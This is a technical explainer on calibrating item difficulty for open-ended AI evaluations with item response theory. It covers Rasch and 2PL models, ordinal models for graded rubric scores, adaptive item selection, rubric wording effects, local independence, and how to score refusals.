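# Item difficulty calibration for open-ended AI capability and safety evaluations

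## What difficulty means for an open-ended test item

Item difficulty calibration estimates how hard each question or task in a test is, separately from how capable the test takers were and how strict the graders were. The method comes from educational testing, where the test takers are students rather than language models, as in AI evaluation. An item is one question or task together with its scoring instructions. A multiple-choice item offers answers to pick from, while an open-ended item asks for free text or a piece of work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from nine countries and the European Union, defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses. Testers often score these responses against a rubric, a written list of what a good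 answer contains.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, gives a harmless example. A historian presents a letter dated October 4, 1955, and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States only introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. An answer that confidently names a building is wrong. A grader might reasonably give partial credit to an answer that notes the odd letterhead but still names a building.

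The same item would be much easier as multiple choice, because an option reading "the letter is not authentic" would reveal the trick. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who built tests at the UK's AI Safety Institute, note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that models can also reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. They wanted questions that resemble the way people use chat systems, too, so they relied more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. Open-ended answers take more work to score, because they run to between 100 and 400 words and a grader has to mark each one as correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. That is a good reason to keep both formats.

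The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. A label such as "PhD level" is therefore no longer much help in predicting whether an item will separate two strong models. Testers need a difficulty estimate based on how models actually answer the item.

### Why an average score is not a difficulty

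The share of models that pass an item depends on the models' ability as well as the item's difficulty, so it is not a reliable estimate of difficulty by itself. Suppose a tester gives item A to models of ability −1 and item B to models of ability +1, where ability is a model's position on the scale that the items measure. Each group passes its item half the time, but B is harder because the models that took it were stronger. Under the simplest of the equations below, A has a difficulty of −1 and B a difficulty of +1. A model of ability 0 would pass A about 73% of the time and B about 27% of the time.

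A pass rate also doesn't show which models passed. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues describe two items that only 10% of systems get right. Success on the first item is unrelated to how good the systems are overall, while the systems that pass the second are the most competent ones. The second item is hard and useful, but the first may be little more than noise.

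*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) contrasts the average score, a "model-free" approach, with item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that estimate ability and item properties together from scored answers. The simplest member is the Rasch model, for items with two outcomes, pass and fail:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The equation depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of passing is 50%, and *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models* (Penfield, 2014) defines difficulty as the ability at which this happens. Both are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7, so a model one logit above an item passes it 73% of the time, and a model two logits above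 passes it 88% of the time. Items A and B are two logits apart, so any given model's odds of passing A are about 7.4 times its odds of passing B.

Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science* that, if the Rasch model holds, the pattern of passes and failures adds no information about ability once the total score is known. A plain average is then enough to rank models that all took the same items. The problem with A and B arose because different models took each one.

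The Rasch model also treats every item as equally sharp. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops that restriction by adding a discrimination for each item, a measure of how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the item's discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. The two items with 10% pass rates differ in this second parameter, which is high for the item that only the best systems solve and near zero for the item with scattered successes. When discrimination varies between items, the total score is no longer a sufficient summary of ability, because a pass on a high-discrimination item provides more information about ability than a pass on a low-discrimination one.

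Both equations assume that answers are scored right or wrong. An item graded as incorrect, partly correct or correct has two steps between grades, so a single number cannot fully represent its difficulty, as Penfield explains. Ordinal models for such items give each step its own threshold. Patel and colleagues instead treat their graded scores as continuous between 0 and 1, and define an item's difficulty as the ability at which the expected score, on a transformed scale, corresponds to 0.5.

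### A scale with no natural zero

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore every predicted pass rate, unchanged, so both versions fit any data equally well. With the 2PL, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. Whoever fits the equations has to fix the zero (and, with the 2PL, the size of the unit) by convention. One common choice is to set the average ability of the test takers to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Until someone links the scales of two calibrations, a difficulty of 1.5 on one may describe a very different item from a difficulty of 1.5 on the other.

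Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch developed the models behind item response theory (IRT) in the 1950s and 1960s for human tests, and IRT went on to shape the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL. On these tests, zero on the difficulty scale represents an average candidate. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, applied IRT to language processing, as far as they knew for the first time, and still defined zero by human performance. They asked crowd workers whether the first sentence in each of 180 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. About 1,000 people answered each set of 90 pairs, and the researchers scored their labels right or wrong. They then discarded pairs that fitted the model badly or did little to separate stronger from weaker respondents, which left 124.

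They then scored one neural network on the calibrated items. It had an accuracy of 96.5% on one set of implications, but its ability was −0.13, slightly below the average crowd worker. Its accuracy was only 78.9% on the harder set of contradictions, but its ability there was 1.78, above about 96% of the crowd. People also found the implications easy, so near-perfect accuracy on them was not unusual. The comparison is loose because the accuracies cover a larger pool of pairs than the calibrated ones.

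In the same year, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used machines both to calibrate the items and as the test takers being measured. These were 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods, which sorted data points such as heart-disease records into categories and were not language systems. Each answer was again scored as right or wrong. Most later work on language models also calibrates items on other AI models. This is far cheaper than recruiting a thousand people, but the resulting difficulty describes how hard an item is for the models used in the calibration and may not hold for other models.

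### What calibration is for

One use of item difficulties is to compare models that took different items, which is a common need. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems that grew over time. Older models had attempted only the first 713 or 880 problems, so the table of 72 models by 1,055 problems was about 89% full. A newer model's average score therefore covers problems that an older model did not attempt. If the difficulties are known, an evaluator can estimate each model's ability from the items it took.

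GIM has a similar problem. At its highest thinking setting, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer on 2.3% of attempts, which Patel and colleagues attribute to infrastructure. Scoring those attempts as zeros put the model's average below its average at the next setting down, and treating them as missing reversed the order. Treating them as missing is right if the aim is to measure what the model can do, though a user would still have received no usable answer. The correction changes little elsewhere. Across 47 combinations of model and thinking setting, the plain average and the estimated ability correlate at about 0.99.

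Patel and colleagues also tested whether their item difficulties would work for a new configuration. They removed each of the 47 configurations in turn, calibrated the items on the rest, and scored the removed one using those difficulties. The estimates moved by at most 0.063 logits. Such evidence from graded scores is rare, but the test was lenient. The 47 configurations come from only 22 models and a group of human–AI teams, so closely related configurations often remained in the data when one was removed.

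Calibration also shows whether a test suits the models that take it, because difficulty and ability share a scale. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. In GIM, the strongest model configuration has an ability of about 1.6, while the middle 90% of item difficulties run from about −3.3 to 10.3, which leaves plenty of room for stronger models. However, no model came anywhere near an ability of 10, so a difficulty of 10 is an extrapolation. It is safer to read it as "well beyond every model tested" than as a measured distance.

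Difficulty labels on individual items can also look wrong when compared with statistical estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a related class of statistical models to estimate question difficulties. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, the analysis covered 22 language models on three benchmarks and measured the proportion of correct outputs. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. Perhaps people and models find different questions hard, or the labels were poor to begin with. Either way, the labels would have been a bad guide for choosing items.

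### Choosing items to suit the model

The most developed use of calibration is adaptive testing, in which each answer determines which item comes next. An item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, because the outcome is then most uncertain. The formal measure is Fisher information, which for the 2PL is:

information = discrimination² × P(pass) × P(fail)

An item with a discrimination of 1 has a Fisher information of 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and about 0.018 when they are four logits apart. Roughly 14 items at that distance therefore provide as much information about ability as one item whose difficulty matches it.

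In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built a system called Fluid Benchmarking on this principle. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six well-known benchmarks, calibrating the items on right-or-wrong results from a reference panel of 102 language models. To test a new model, the system gives it one item, estimates its ability from the answer, picks the unused item with the highest information at that ability, and repeats until it has given a fixed number of items.

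Hofmann and colleagues tested six other language models, each with 61 to 94 checkpoints saved during training. They compared three procedures: random items scored by plain accuracy, random items scored by an IRT ability estimate, and adaptively chosen items scored by an IRT ability estimate. They used two measures, both better when lower: the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its standing on another benchmark of the same capability, and how much its measured performance varied from one checkpoint to the next.

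| Measure and number of items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank, 100 items | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Error in predicted rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Step-to-step variation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Step-to-step variation, 100 items | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
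| Step-to-step variation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in predicted rank comes from replacing accuracy with ability, and by 500 items adaptive item selection adds almost nothing. Adaptive selection accounts for most of the improvement in steadiness, however, and at 500 items random selection with IRT is slightly less steady than plain accuracy.

Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. In samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it included 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, and the information formula squares the discrimination, so the method rarely selects them. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test as soon as the ability estimate was precise enough, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and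 more than 80 midway through.

These savings should matter more for open-ended items, where every answer needs a grader. Scoring one configuration once on GIM takes more than 4,000 calls to a grading model. But the Fluid Benchmarking results come from right-or-wrong scores and models still in training, so the gains may differ in size for graded answers from finished models.

The panel's results also cannot show how hard an item is if none of the 102 models passed it, so all such items get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than the whole panel will quickly reach those items, and the system then has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with results from newer models.

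## From a free-text answer to an ordered score

An open-ended item includes its scoring instructions, so changing those instructions can make the item harder or easier even if the question stays the same. In the procedure that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen described for the UK's AI Safety Institute, the institute wrote scoring guidance for each question on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. It included the middle grade to show when a model is close to a correct answer, which a pass-or-fail score would hide.

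The question and the grading guidance have to match. If the guidance requires two points from a list of five, the question must ask for two, or a model that gives one good point will lose credit for omitting something the question didn't request. If the question asks only for a name but the guidance adds background, an automated grader may mark the name alone as partially correct. Either mistake makes the item look harder than it should. The institute therefore ran two to three rounds in which people or AI systems answered the questions and the authors then revised the questions and guidance together. If the answers were hard to grade, the guidance probably needed changing. Each revision changes the item, so a difficulty estimate from an earlier round may no longer apply.

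Models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so the institute typically collected five answers per question and averaged the grades. The average doesn't show how the grades were distributed. If a correct answer counts 1, a partially correct one 0.5 and an incorrect one 0, a model with five partially correct answers averages 0.5, and so does a model with two correct, two incorrect and one partially correct. Anyone who plans to fit an ordinal model should therefore keep the five separate grades. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen add that, for some risks, the best answer may be more informative than the average. Scoring only the best answer would in itself make items look easier, because a model that is right 30% of the time gets at least one of five independent attempts right about 83% of the time.

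Their account predates the institute's renaming in February 2025, so current practice there may differ. In a more recent study from medicine, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 cancer patients, using 17,688 criteria tailored to individual patients. For most criteria, an AI grader chooses between met (1 point), partial (0.5, where the criterion allows it), omission (0) and error (−0.5). The rest have only two outcomes, met and not met.

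### Three scoring designs

The institute's graders give the whole answer a single grade, while Zhang and colleagues grade many criteria and add up the results. An evaluator can also calibrate each criterion as a separate item instead of summing them.

| Design | Data from one answer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic grade | One score with a few ordered categories | Few thresholds to estimate | Little detail about what went wrong |
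| Sum of rubric criteria | One score with many possible values | Finer distinctions between answers | Very different answers can get the same total |
| Each criterion as an item | Many separate scores, usually met or not met | A difficulty for every requirement | Scores from the same answer are not independent |

The cancer benchmark shows the drawback of sums. Zhang and colleagues raise any negative total to zero, so an answer with an error on every criterion scores the same as one that leaves everything out, even though a doctor would probably find the first more dangerous.

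### How the same answer earns different scores

Suppose a question asks what to do when oil catches fire in a pan. Rubric A gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three steps: turn off the heat, cover the pan, and keep water away. It gives another 4 points for advice to leave and call the fire service if the fire spreads. A model's answer includes that advice but mentions only one of the three steps, covering the pan. The answer gets 10 out of 10 under Rubric A. Rubric B keeps the 4 points for the advice but gives 2 points for each of the three steps, so the same answer gets 6. If a rubric gave the 6 points only for mentioning all three steps, the answer would get 4.

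The wording of one criterion can change an item's difficulty substantially. Suppose a model of ability 0 mentions each of three steps half the time, independently of the others. It passes 87.5% of the time if the criterion requires at least one step, and 12.5% of the time if the criterion requires all three. Under the Rasch model, those pass rates correspond to difficulties of about −1.9 and +1.9, a gap of almost four logits. The gap would be smaller if models tended to mention the steps together, and would vanish if they always mentioned all three or none.

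In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) ran this kind of comparison on real rubrics, mainly those of HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Graders mark each criterion as met or not met, and the points add up to a graded score. Dixit and Hosseini split criteria that bundled several requirements into equally weighted parts, then had the same grader score the same answers again. In conversations with such a criterion, splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the model and grader, while splitting "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient, both kinds of split would have moved scores in the same direction.

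The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller. When Dixit and Hosseini scored six models with a common grader, splitting every bundle lowered the models' averages by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. This is partly reassuring for calibration, because if every model loses about the same amount, the items have become harder but the models' relative abilities have hardly changed. However, Dixit and Hosseini did not fit item difficulties, and a stable ranking of six models doesn't show that each item's difficulty is stable. They also point out that the physician may have intended the original rule. "At least one of" makes sense when the listed actions are alternatives, but it is a poor rule for my pan fire example, where a good answer needs all three steps.

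Partial credit can also be deliberately disproportionate to how much of the answer is right. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) studies Vietnam's school graduation exam, in which some questions consist of four true-or-false statements. Candidates earn 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points for getting zero to four statements right, so three right answers earn half a point instead of three quarters. These questions are not free text, but their scores are ordered in the same way. The eight models in the study earned between 0.020 and 0.159 points less per question than they would have with proportional credit. On the 2025 history exam, the difference lowered Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th.

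The loss depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across questions. On four questions in the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right and earned 1.75 points. A fixed pattern of answers, chosen without reading the questions, got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35 points, although both had 11 of the 16 statements correct.

An ordinal model would avoid part of this problem, because it can use the five categories and ignore their points. More correct statements put an answer in a higher category under either scheme, so the question's thresholds are the same. The points matter when an evaluator averages them or treats them as a continuous score, as Patel and colleagues did with GIM. A bundled criterion is harder to repair, because if a grader records only that an answer mentioned "at least one" step, nobody can later tell whether it mentioned one or three.

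### Why criteria on one answer are not independent

Splitting bundles produces more criteria, but not necessarily more independent evidence. IRT models assume local independence, meaning that once an AI model's ability is known, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. Separate questions come fairly close to meeting this assumption. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a check called Yen's Q3, which subtracts the score predicted by the fitted IRT model from each actual score, then correlates the remainders for each pair of items. The average correlation was close to zero on several benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, only about 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20, a common warning level.

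Results on criteria applied to the same answer depend on features of that answer as well as on the model's ability. A model that misreads the question may fail nearly all of the criteria, and a long answer may meet several simply by including more material. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested this overlap by editing answers to target one criterion and checking whether the results on others in the same rubric also changed. In the expert-written rubrics, 53% of the criteria that answers initially passed and 29% of those they initially failed showed some redundancy.

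Simple correlations between criteria are weaker evidence against local independence, because a strong agent tends to do well on everything and some correlation would appear even if local independence held. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that five criteria, scored on 210 attempts, probably reflected only two or three underlying qualities. Even the least related pair had a correlation of 0.45. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applied criteria to search results and fitted a 2PL. The correlations between criteria averaged 0.60 in absolute value before the model accounted for document quality. The leftover correlations averaged 0.123, which is below the warning level but still matters when there are many criteria.

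Suppose an answer has 20 criteria, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability. Each contributes a Fisher information of 0.25, for a total of 5. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the information, or about 0.45 logits. But suppose every pair of criteria has a correlation of just 0.1 after accounting for ability. The variance of the total score is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be if the criteria were independent. The 20 criteria provide about as much information as seven independent ones, and the standard error is about 0.76 logits.

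One remedy is to add up the criteria for each answer and calibrate the total as a single polytomous score. Overlapping criteria then no longer count as separate evidence, but their individual difficulties are lost. Another is to keep the criteria separate but calculate the uncertainty from larger units. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole patients, together with all their criteria, to see how much the scores varied. This gives a more realistic margin of error than resampling individual criteria.

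### Selecting criteria with CalibratedRubric

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion as an item and uses calibration to decide which to keep. The method starts with a large pool of criteria and uses several AI judges to assess whether each output meets them. An earlier method kept a criterion only if all judges agreed on every output, which gets harder as more systems are tested. Chen and colleagues estimate that if each of three judges errs about 4.5% of the time, roughly a quarter of criteria would be kept with 10 systems but only 6.5% with 20.

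Their replacement gives each criterion an agreement score:

agreement score = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + all outputs)

At the strictest setting, a criterion needs an agreement score of at least 0.80, so it is kept if the judges agree on 11 of 12 outputs (0.86) but dropped if they agree on only 9 (0.71). Chen and colleagues then turn the judges' majority vote into a yes-or-no label and fit an IRT model to these labels. Finally, they select criteria one at a time, each time adding the one that gives the most information at ability levels the selected criteria do not yet cover well.

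On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between the AI majority and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Some of that gain probably comes from discarding the criteria that are hardest to judge, so the remaining test may measure less of what requires judgment. On decision-support tasks in FinResearchBench, a finance benchmark, the strictest filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria.

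The selection step saved more work. On the same type of finance task, 49 selected criteria reproduced the ranking of 15 systems with a correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, and taking the most informative criteria did nearly as well as the full procedure. In five of the six datasets, a model in which all criteria share the same discrimination also scored better on standard tests of model fit. The savings therefore seem to come mainly from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty, and there is little evidence that the method can identify which criteria discriminate better between systems.

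All these results use yes-or-no labels. CalibratedRubric can also handle ordered scores with the graded response model, which extends the 2PL to several categories. Chen and colleagues used this model only in a sensitivity analysis, with mixed results. They also left Yen's Q3 for future work. Their selection method adds up information as if the criteria were independent, so it could pick two criteria that measure nearly the same thing and count both in full.

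### What merging categories gains and loses

Evaluators often turn graded scores into yes-or-no labels, or merge two neighboring grades, because some grades are rare. If 5% of a 20-model panel receives a grade, only one model has received it, so any estimate of a threshold next to that grade is close to a guess.

Fewer categories may also make grading more consistent. In the cancer benchmark, human experts and the AI grader gave the same mark 85% to 91% of the time on criteria with two outcomes, compared with 69% to 78% on criteria with up to four. This comparison overstates the advantage of two outcomes, because graders agree by chance more often when there are fewer options. The two groups of criteria also covered different things.

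Merging three grades into pass or fail keeps the difficulty of only one of the two steps between them. Suppose 20 models of ability 0 answer an item, giving 4 correct, 10 partially correct and 6 incorrect answers. If partially correct counts as a pass, the pass rate is 70% and the Rasch difficulty is about −0.85. If it counts as a failure, the pass rate is 20% and the difficulty is about 1.39. The first is the difficulty of getting at least part of the answer right, and the second is the difficulty of getting all of it right.

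Combining omissions and errors in one category can also hide how models fail, showing only that a task is hard. Zhang and colleagues found that when models had to plan a patient's initial tests, they omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. When they had to determine the stage of the cancer, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong.

Merging categories can also distort the remaining thresholds, depending on the ordinal model. In *Collapsing or Not?*, Quan and Wang (2025) simulated tests with 12 items and five score categories, then merged a rare category into one of its neighbors. Under the graded response model, each threshold concerns reaching a given category or any higher one, so removing one threshold leaves the others intact. Under the generalized partial credit model, each threshold compares two adjacent categories, and merging biased the remaining thresholds and sometimes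 the discrimination. The usual test of fit detected the problem only in larger samples. Ability estimates hardly changed under either model, so an evaluator who checks only the ranking of models could miss the bias in the item parameters.

That is awkward for open-ended tests, because Quan and Wang recommend the generalized partial credit model for written answers that earn marks in steps. Their advice for the graded response model is also inconsistent, because their results favor merging a rare category upward but they recommend merging it downward. Their smallest simulated sample had 150 test takers, more than either Fluid Benchmarking or GIM used for calibration. I would keep the original grades, merge only when a category is nearly empty, and report the difficulties both ways.

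### How to score a refusal

The institute's fourth grade, for no answer, covers several situations. Under its example grading prompt, graders give this grade when the answerer refuses on ethical grounds, doesn't know the answer, or replies reluctantly and offers a safer alternative. They also give it whenever they are unsure whether an answer qualifies. Someone still has to decide what the grade means for an item's difficulty.

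Suppose models of ability 0 give 100 responses to an item: 40 correct, 20 incorrect and 40 refusals. If refusals count as zero, the pass rate is 40% and the Rasch difficulty is about 0.41. If they count as missing, the pass rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the difficulty is about −0.69, which is 1.1 logits lower. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it useful to look at both the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those the model attempted.

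How to score a refusal depends on the aim, as with GPT-5.4's failed attempts on GIM. Counting it as zero makes the item look too hard if the models know the answer but decline to give it. Treating it as missing assumes that, among models of equal ability, those that refuse would have done as well as those that answer. If models mostly refuse when they don't know the answer, this assumption is wrong and the item will look too easy.

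Giving refusals their own category keeps them distinct from wrong answers, but an ordinal model requires the categories to be ranked. A refusal is not clearly better or worse than a wrong answer, and the right order may differ between an AI model that lacks knowledge and one trained to decline. It is usually safer to record separately whether the model answered and how good the answer was. Even then, the quality scores come only from the models that answered, so if all the strong models refuse an item, its estimated difficulty depends entirely on the weaker ones. How to interpret the refusals themselves is a separate problem for safety tests.

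## Ordinal models that turn graded scores into difficulty estimates

An ordinal model can estimate an item's difficulty from all the grades on an ordered scale, such as 0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct and 2 for correct. The simplest one is ordered logistic regression. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality, equal to the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty, plus random variation. An answer gets 0 if its quality is below the lower of two cutpoints, 1 if it is between them, and 2 if it is above the upper one.

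If the random variation follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, the chances of the grades follow this equation:

logit P(score at most k) = cutpoint k − (ability − difficulty)

The logit is the log-odds. Suppose the cutpoints are −1 and +1. An AI model of ability 0 taking an item of difficulty 0 has a 27% chance of scoring 0 and a 73% chance of scoring at most 1, so its chances of scoring 0, 1 and 2 are 27%, 46% and 27%. On an item of difficulty 1, the same AI model's chances are 50%, 38% and 12%.

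The UK AI Security Institute has built this kind of model into optstop, a tool that decides when an evaluation has collected enough answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the hierarchical version that optstop uses for rubric scores from 0 to 10. In this version, items vary around a group average, and estimates for items with few answers draw on data from the other items. In a test on 200 writing tasks with 10 planned attempts each, optstop would have skipped between 57% and 92% of the attempts while barely changing the average score. However, optstop estimates the most common grade across a group of items, not a difficulty for each item that evaluators could reuse with other AI models.

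### Testing whether items share the same cutpoints

The equation above has one difficulty per item and one set of cutpoints for the whole test. A harder item therefore shifts every cutpoint up by the same amount, and the distance between "partially correct" and "correct" is the same on every item. Statisticians call this the proportional odds assumption. It is plausible when the grades mean the same thing on every item, as with a general scale for writing quality, but much less so when each question has its own grading guidance. Partial credit may then require one easy fact on one item and nearly the whole answer on another.

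An evaluator can check whether items share cutpoints by comparing two pass-or-fail difficulties for each item, one counting partially correct answers as passes and the other as failures. If they do, the gap between the two difficulties should be about the same for every item. In the earlier example, where 20 AI models gave 4 correct, 10 partially correct and 6 incorrect answers, the gap was about 2.2 logits. If the same models give 9 correct, 2 partially correct and 9 incorrect answers to another item, its gap is only 0.4 logits. The difference of 1.8 between the gaps has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is probably not due to chance.

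With many items, though, a few gaps will look unusual by chance. A better test is to fit the data twice, once with shared cutpoints and once with separate cutpoints for each item, and check whether the separate cutpoints improve the fit by more than chance would. For 50 items with three grades, separate cutpoints add 49 parameters, so the usual test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with 49 degrees of freedom. That approximation can be poor with only a few dozen AI models. The evaluator can instead simulate grades from the shared-cutpoint version many times and count how often the gain is at least as large as in the real data.

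### The graded response model

If the items don't share cutpoints, the natural next step is to give each item its own. Adding an item's difficulty to a cutpoint gives a threshold on the ability scale. The graded response model estimates each item's thresholds separately and also gives each item a discrimination:

P(score at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − threshold k)))

This is the 2PL equation applied to the question "did the answer get at least grade k?" The threshold for grade k is therefore the ability at which an AI model has a 50% chance of getting grade k or higher. An item with three grades has two thresholds and one discrimination parameter.

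The chance of getting a particular grade is the chance of scoring at least that grade minus the chance of scoring higher. In an example from Penfield, a test taker has a 50% chance of scoring at least 1 and a 20% chance of scoring 2, so the chance of scoring exactly 1 is 30%. The thresholds are always in order, because nobody can be more likely to score 2 than to score at least 1. The chance of scoring exactly 1 is highest for a test taker whose ability is halfway between the two thresholds.

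The thresholds can only describe grades that graders gave. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted the graded response model to scores from seven AI graders. They note that a grader using all of a five-point scale yields four thresholds, while one that gives only 3, 4 and 5 yields two. Item calibration has the same problem. If no AI model in the reference panel gets full marks on an item, the item's grades show only that its top threshold is probably high.

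The scale can measure a trait instead of a skill. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applied a version with five scales to questionnaires that language models answered with seven-point ratings. An item's thresholds then show how strong a trait must be for a model to typically give a certain rating or higher.

### Models that compare neighboring grades

At each step k, the partial credit model describes the share of answers that score k among only those that score k − 1 or k.

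P(score k, given k − 1 or k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − threshold k)))

Here a threshold is the ability at which two neighboring grades are equally likely. For an item graded 0 to 2, grade 0 has a weight of 1, grade 1 has a weight of exp(ability − threshold 1), and grade 2 has the weight of grade 1 times exp(ability − threshold 2). The probability of each grade is its weight divided by the sum of all three. With thresholds of −1 and +1 and an ability of 0, the weights are 1, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 21%, 58% and 21%. The graded response model gives 27%, 46% and 27% for the same thresholds and ability when discrimination is 1, so thresholds from the two models aren't directly comparable.

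The generalized partial credit model adds a discrimination parameter for each item, which multiplies the difference between ability and threshold. The threshold is still the ability level at which two neighboring grades are equally likely.

The rating scale model simplifies the partial credit model instead. Each threshold is the sum of an item's center and a step that all the items share, so this model also assumes that a harder item shifts every threshold equally. The assumption saves a lot of parameters, especially for long scales:

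| Model | Parameters for 50 items with 3 grades | Parameters for 50 items scored 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 52 | 60 |
| Partial credit | 100 | 500 |
| Generalized partial credit or graded response | 150 | 550 |

Steps shared by one set of items can fail to fit another. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) fitted separate rating scale models to people's four-category answers about PCs and about mobile devices. The three steps for PCs were almost evenly spaced, at −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55. For mobile devices they were −2.25, −0.72 and 2.97, with the lower two much closer together. The standard errors were only 0.02 to 0.03. Forcing one set of steps on both topics would have misplaced several thresholds by a logit or so. These data come from human respondents, but an AI test that mixes chemistry questions with coding tasks could easily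 have the same problem.

Some tasks have stages that must happen in order. An agent might need to find a bug before it can fix it, and fix it before it can pass the tests. Penfield describes a sequential model for such cases, in which each threshold reflects the chance of completing a stage after completing the one before. If an AI model has a 70% chance of completing stage one and then a 40% chance of completing stage two, its chances of scoring 0, 1 and 2 are 30%, 42% and 28%. The upper threshold shows how hard stage two is for AI models that reach it, so it could be low even if few of them do.

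Penfield also covers the nominal response model, which doesn't need ordered categories, so it could handle refusals without ranking them against wrong answers. However, each category beyond a reference category needs two parameters of its own, and the item no longer has thresholds that run from worse to better.

### Two items with the same average score

Suppose two items under the graded response model both have discrimination 1, but the wide item has thresholds of −1 and +1 and the narrow item has thresholds of −0.2 and +0.2. A question that asks for several separate safety steps might be wide, because many answers will include only some of them. The forged letter with the ZIP code might be narrow, because a model that spots the problem will usually conclude that the letter is a fake.

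| Ability | Item | Incorrect | Partially correct | Correct | Expected score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wide | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Narrow | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Wide | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| 2 | Narrow | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.76 |

At ability 0, the two items have the same expected score, but the narrow item produces mostly all-or-nothing results. At ability 2, the expected scores are still close. The stronger AI model is more likely to get full marks on the narrow item than on the other item, but it is also about twice as likely to get nothing.

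The narrow item also shows why the partial credit model can return thresholds out of order. At ability 0, a partially correct answer is less likely than either an incorrect or a correct one. It therefore becomes as likely as an incorrect answer only at a higher ability, and as likely as a correct answer only at a lower ability. Partial credit thresholds of about +1.5 for the lower step and −1.5 for the upper step reproduce the probabilities at ability 0.

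This means that "partially correct" is not the most likely grade at any ability, not that full credit is easier to get than partial credit. For a graded response item with three grades and discrimination 1, this happens when the thresholds are less than about 1.4 logits apart. The thresholds still stay in order because each one describes reaching a given grade or higher.

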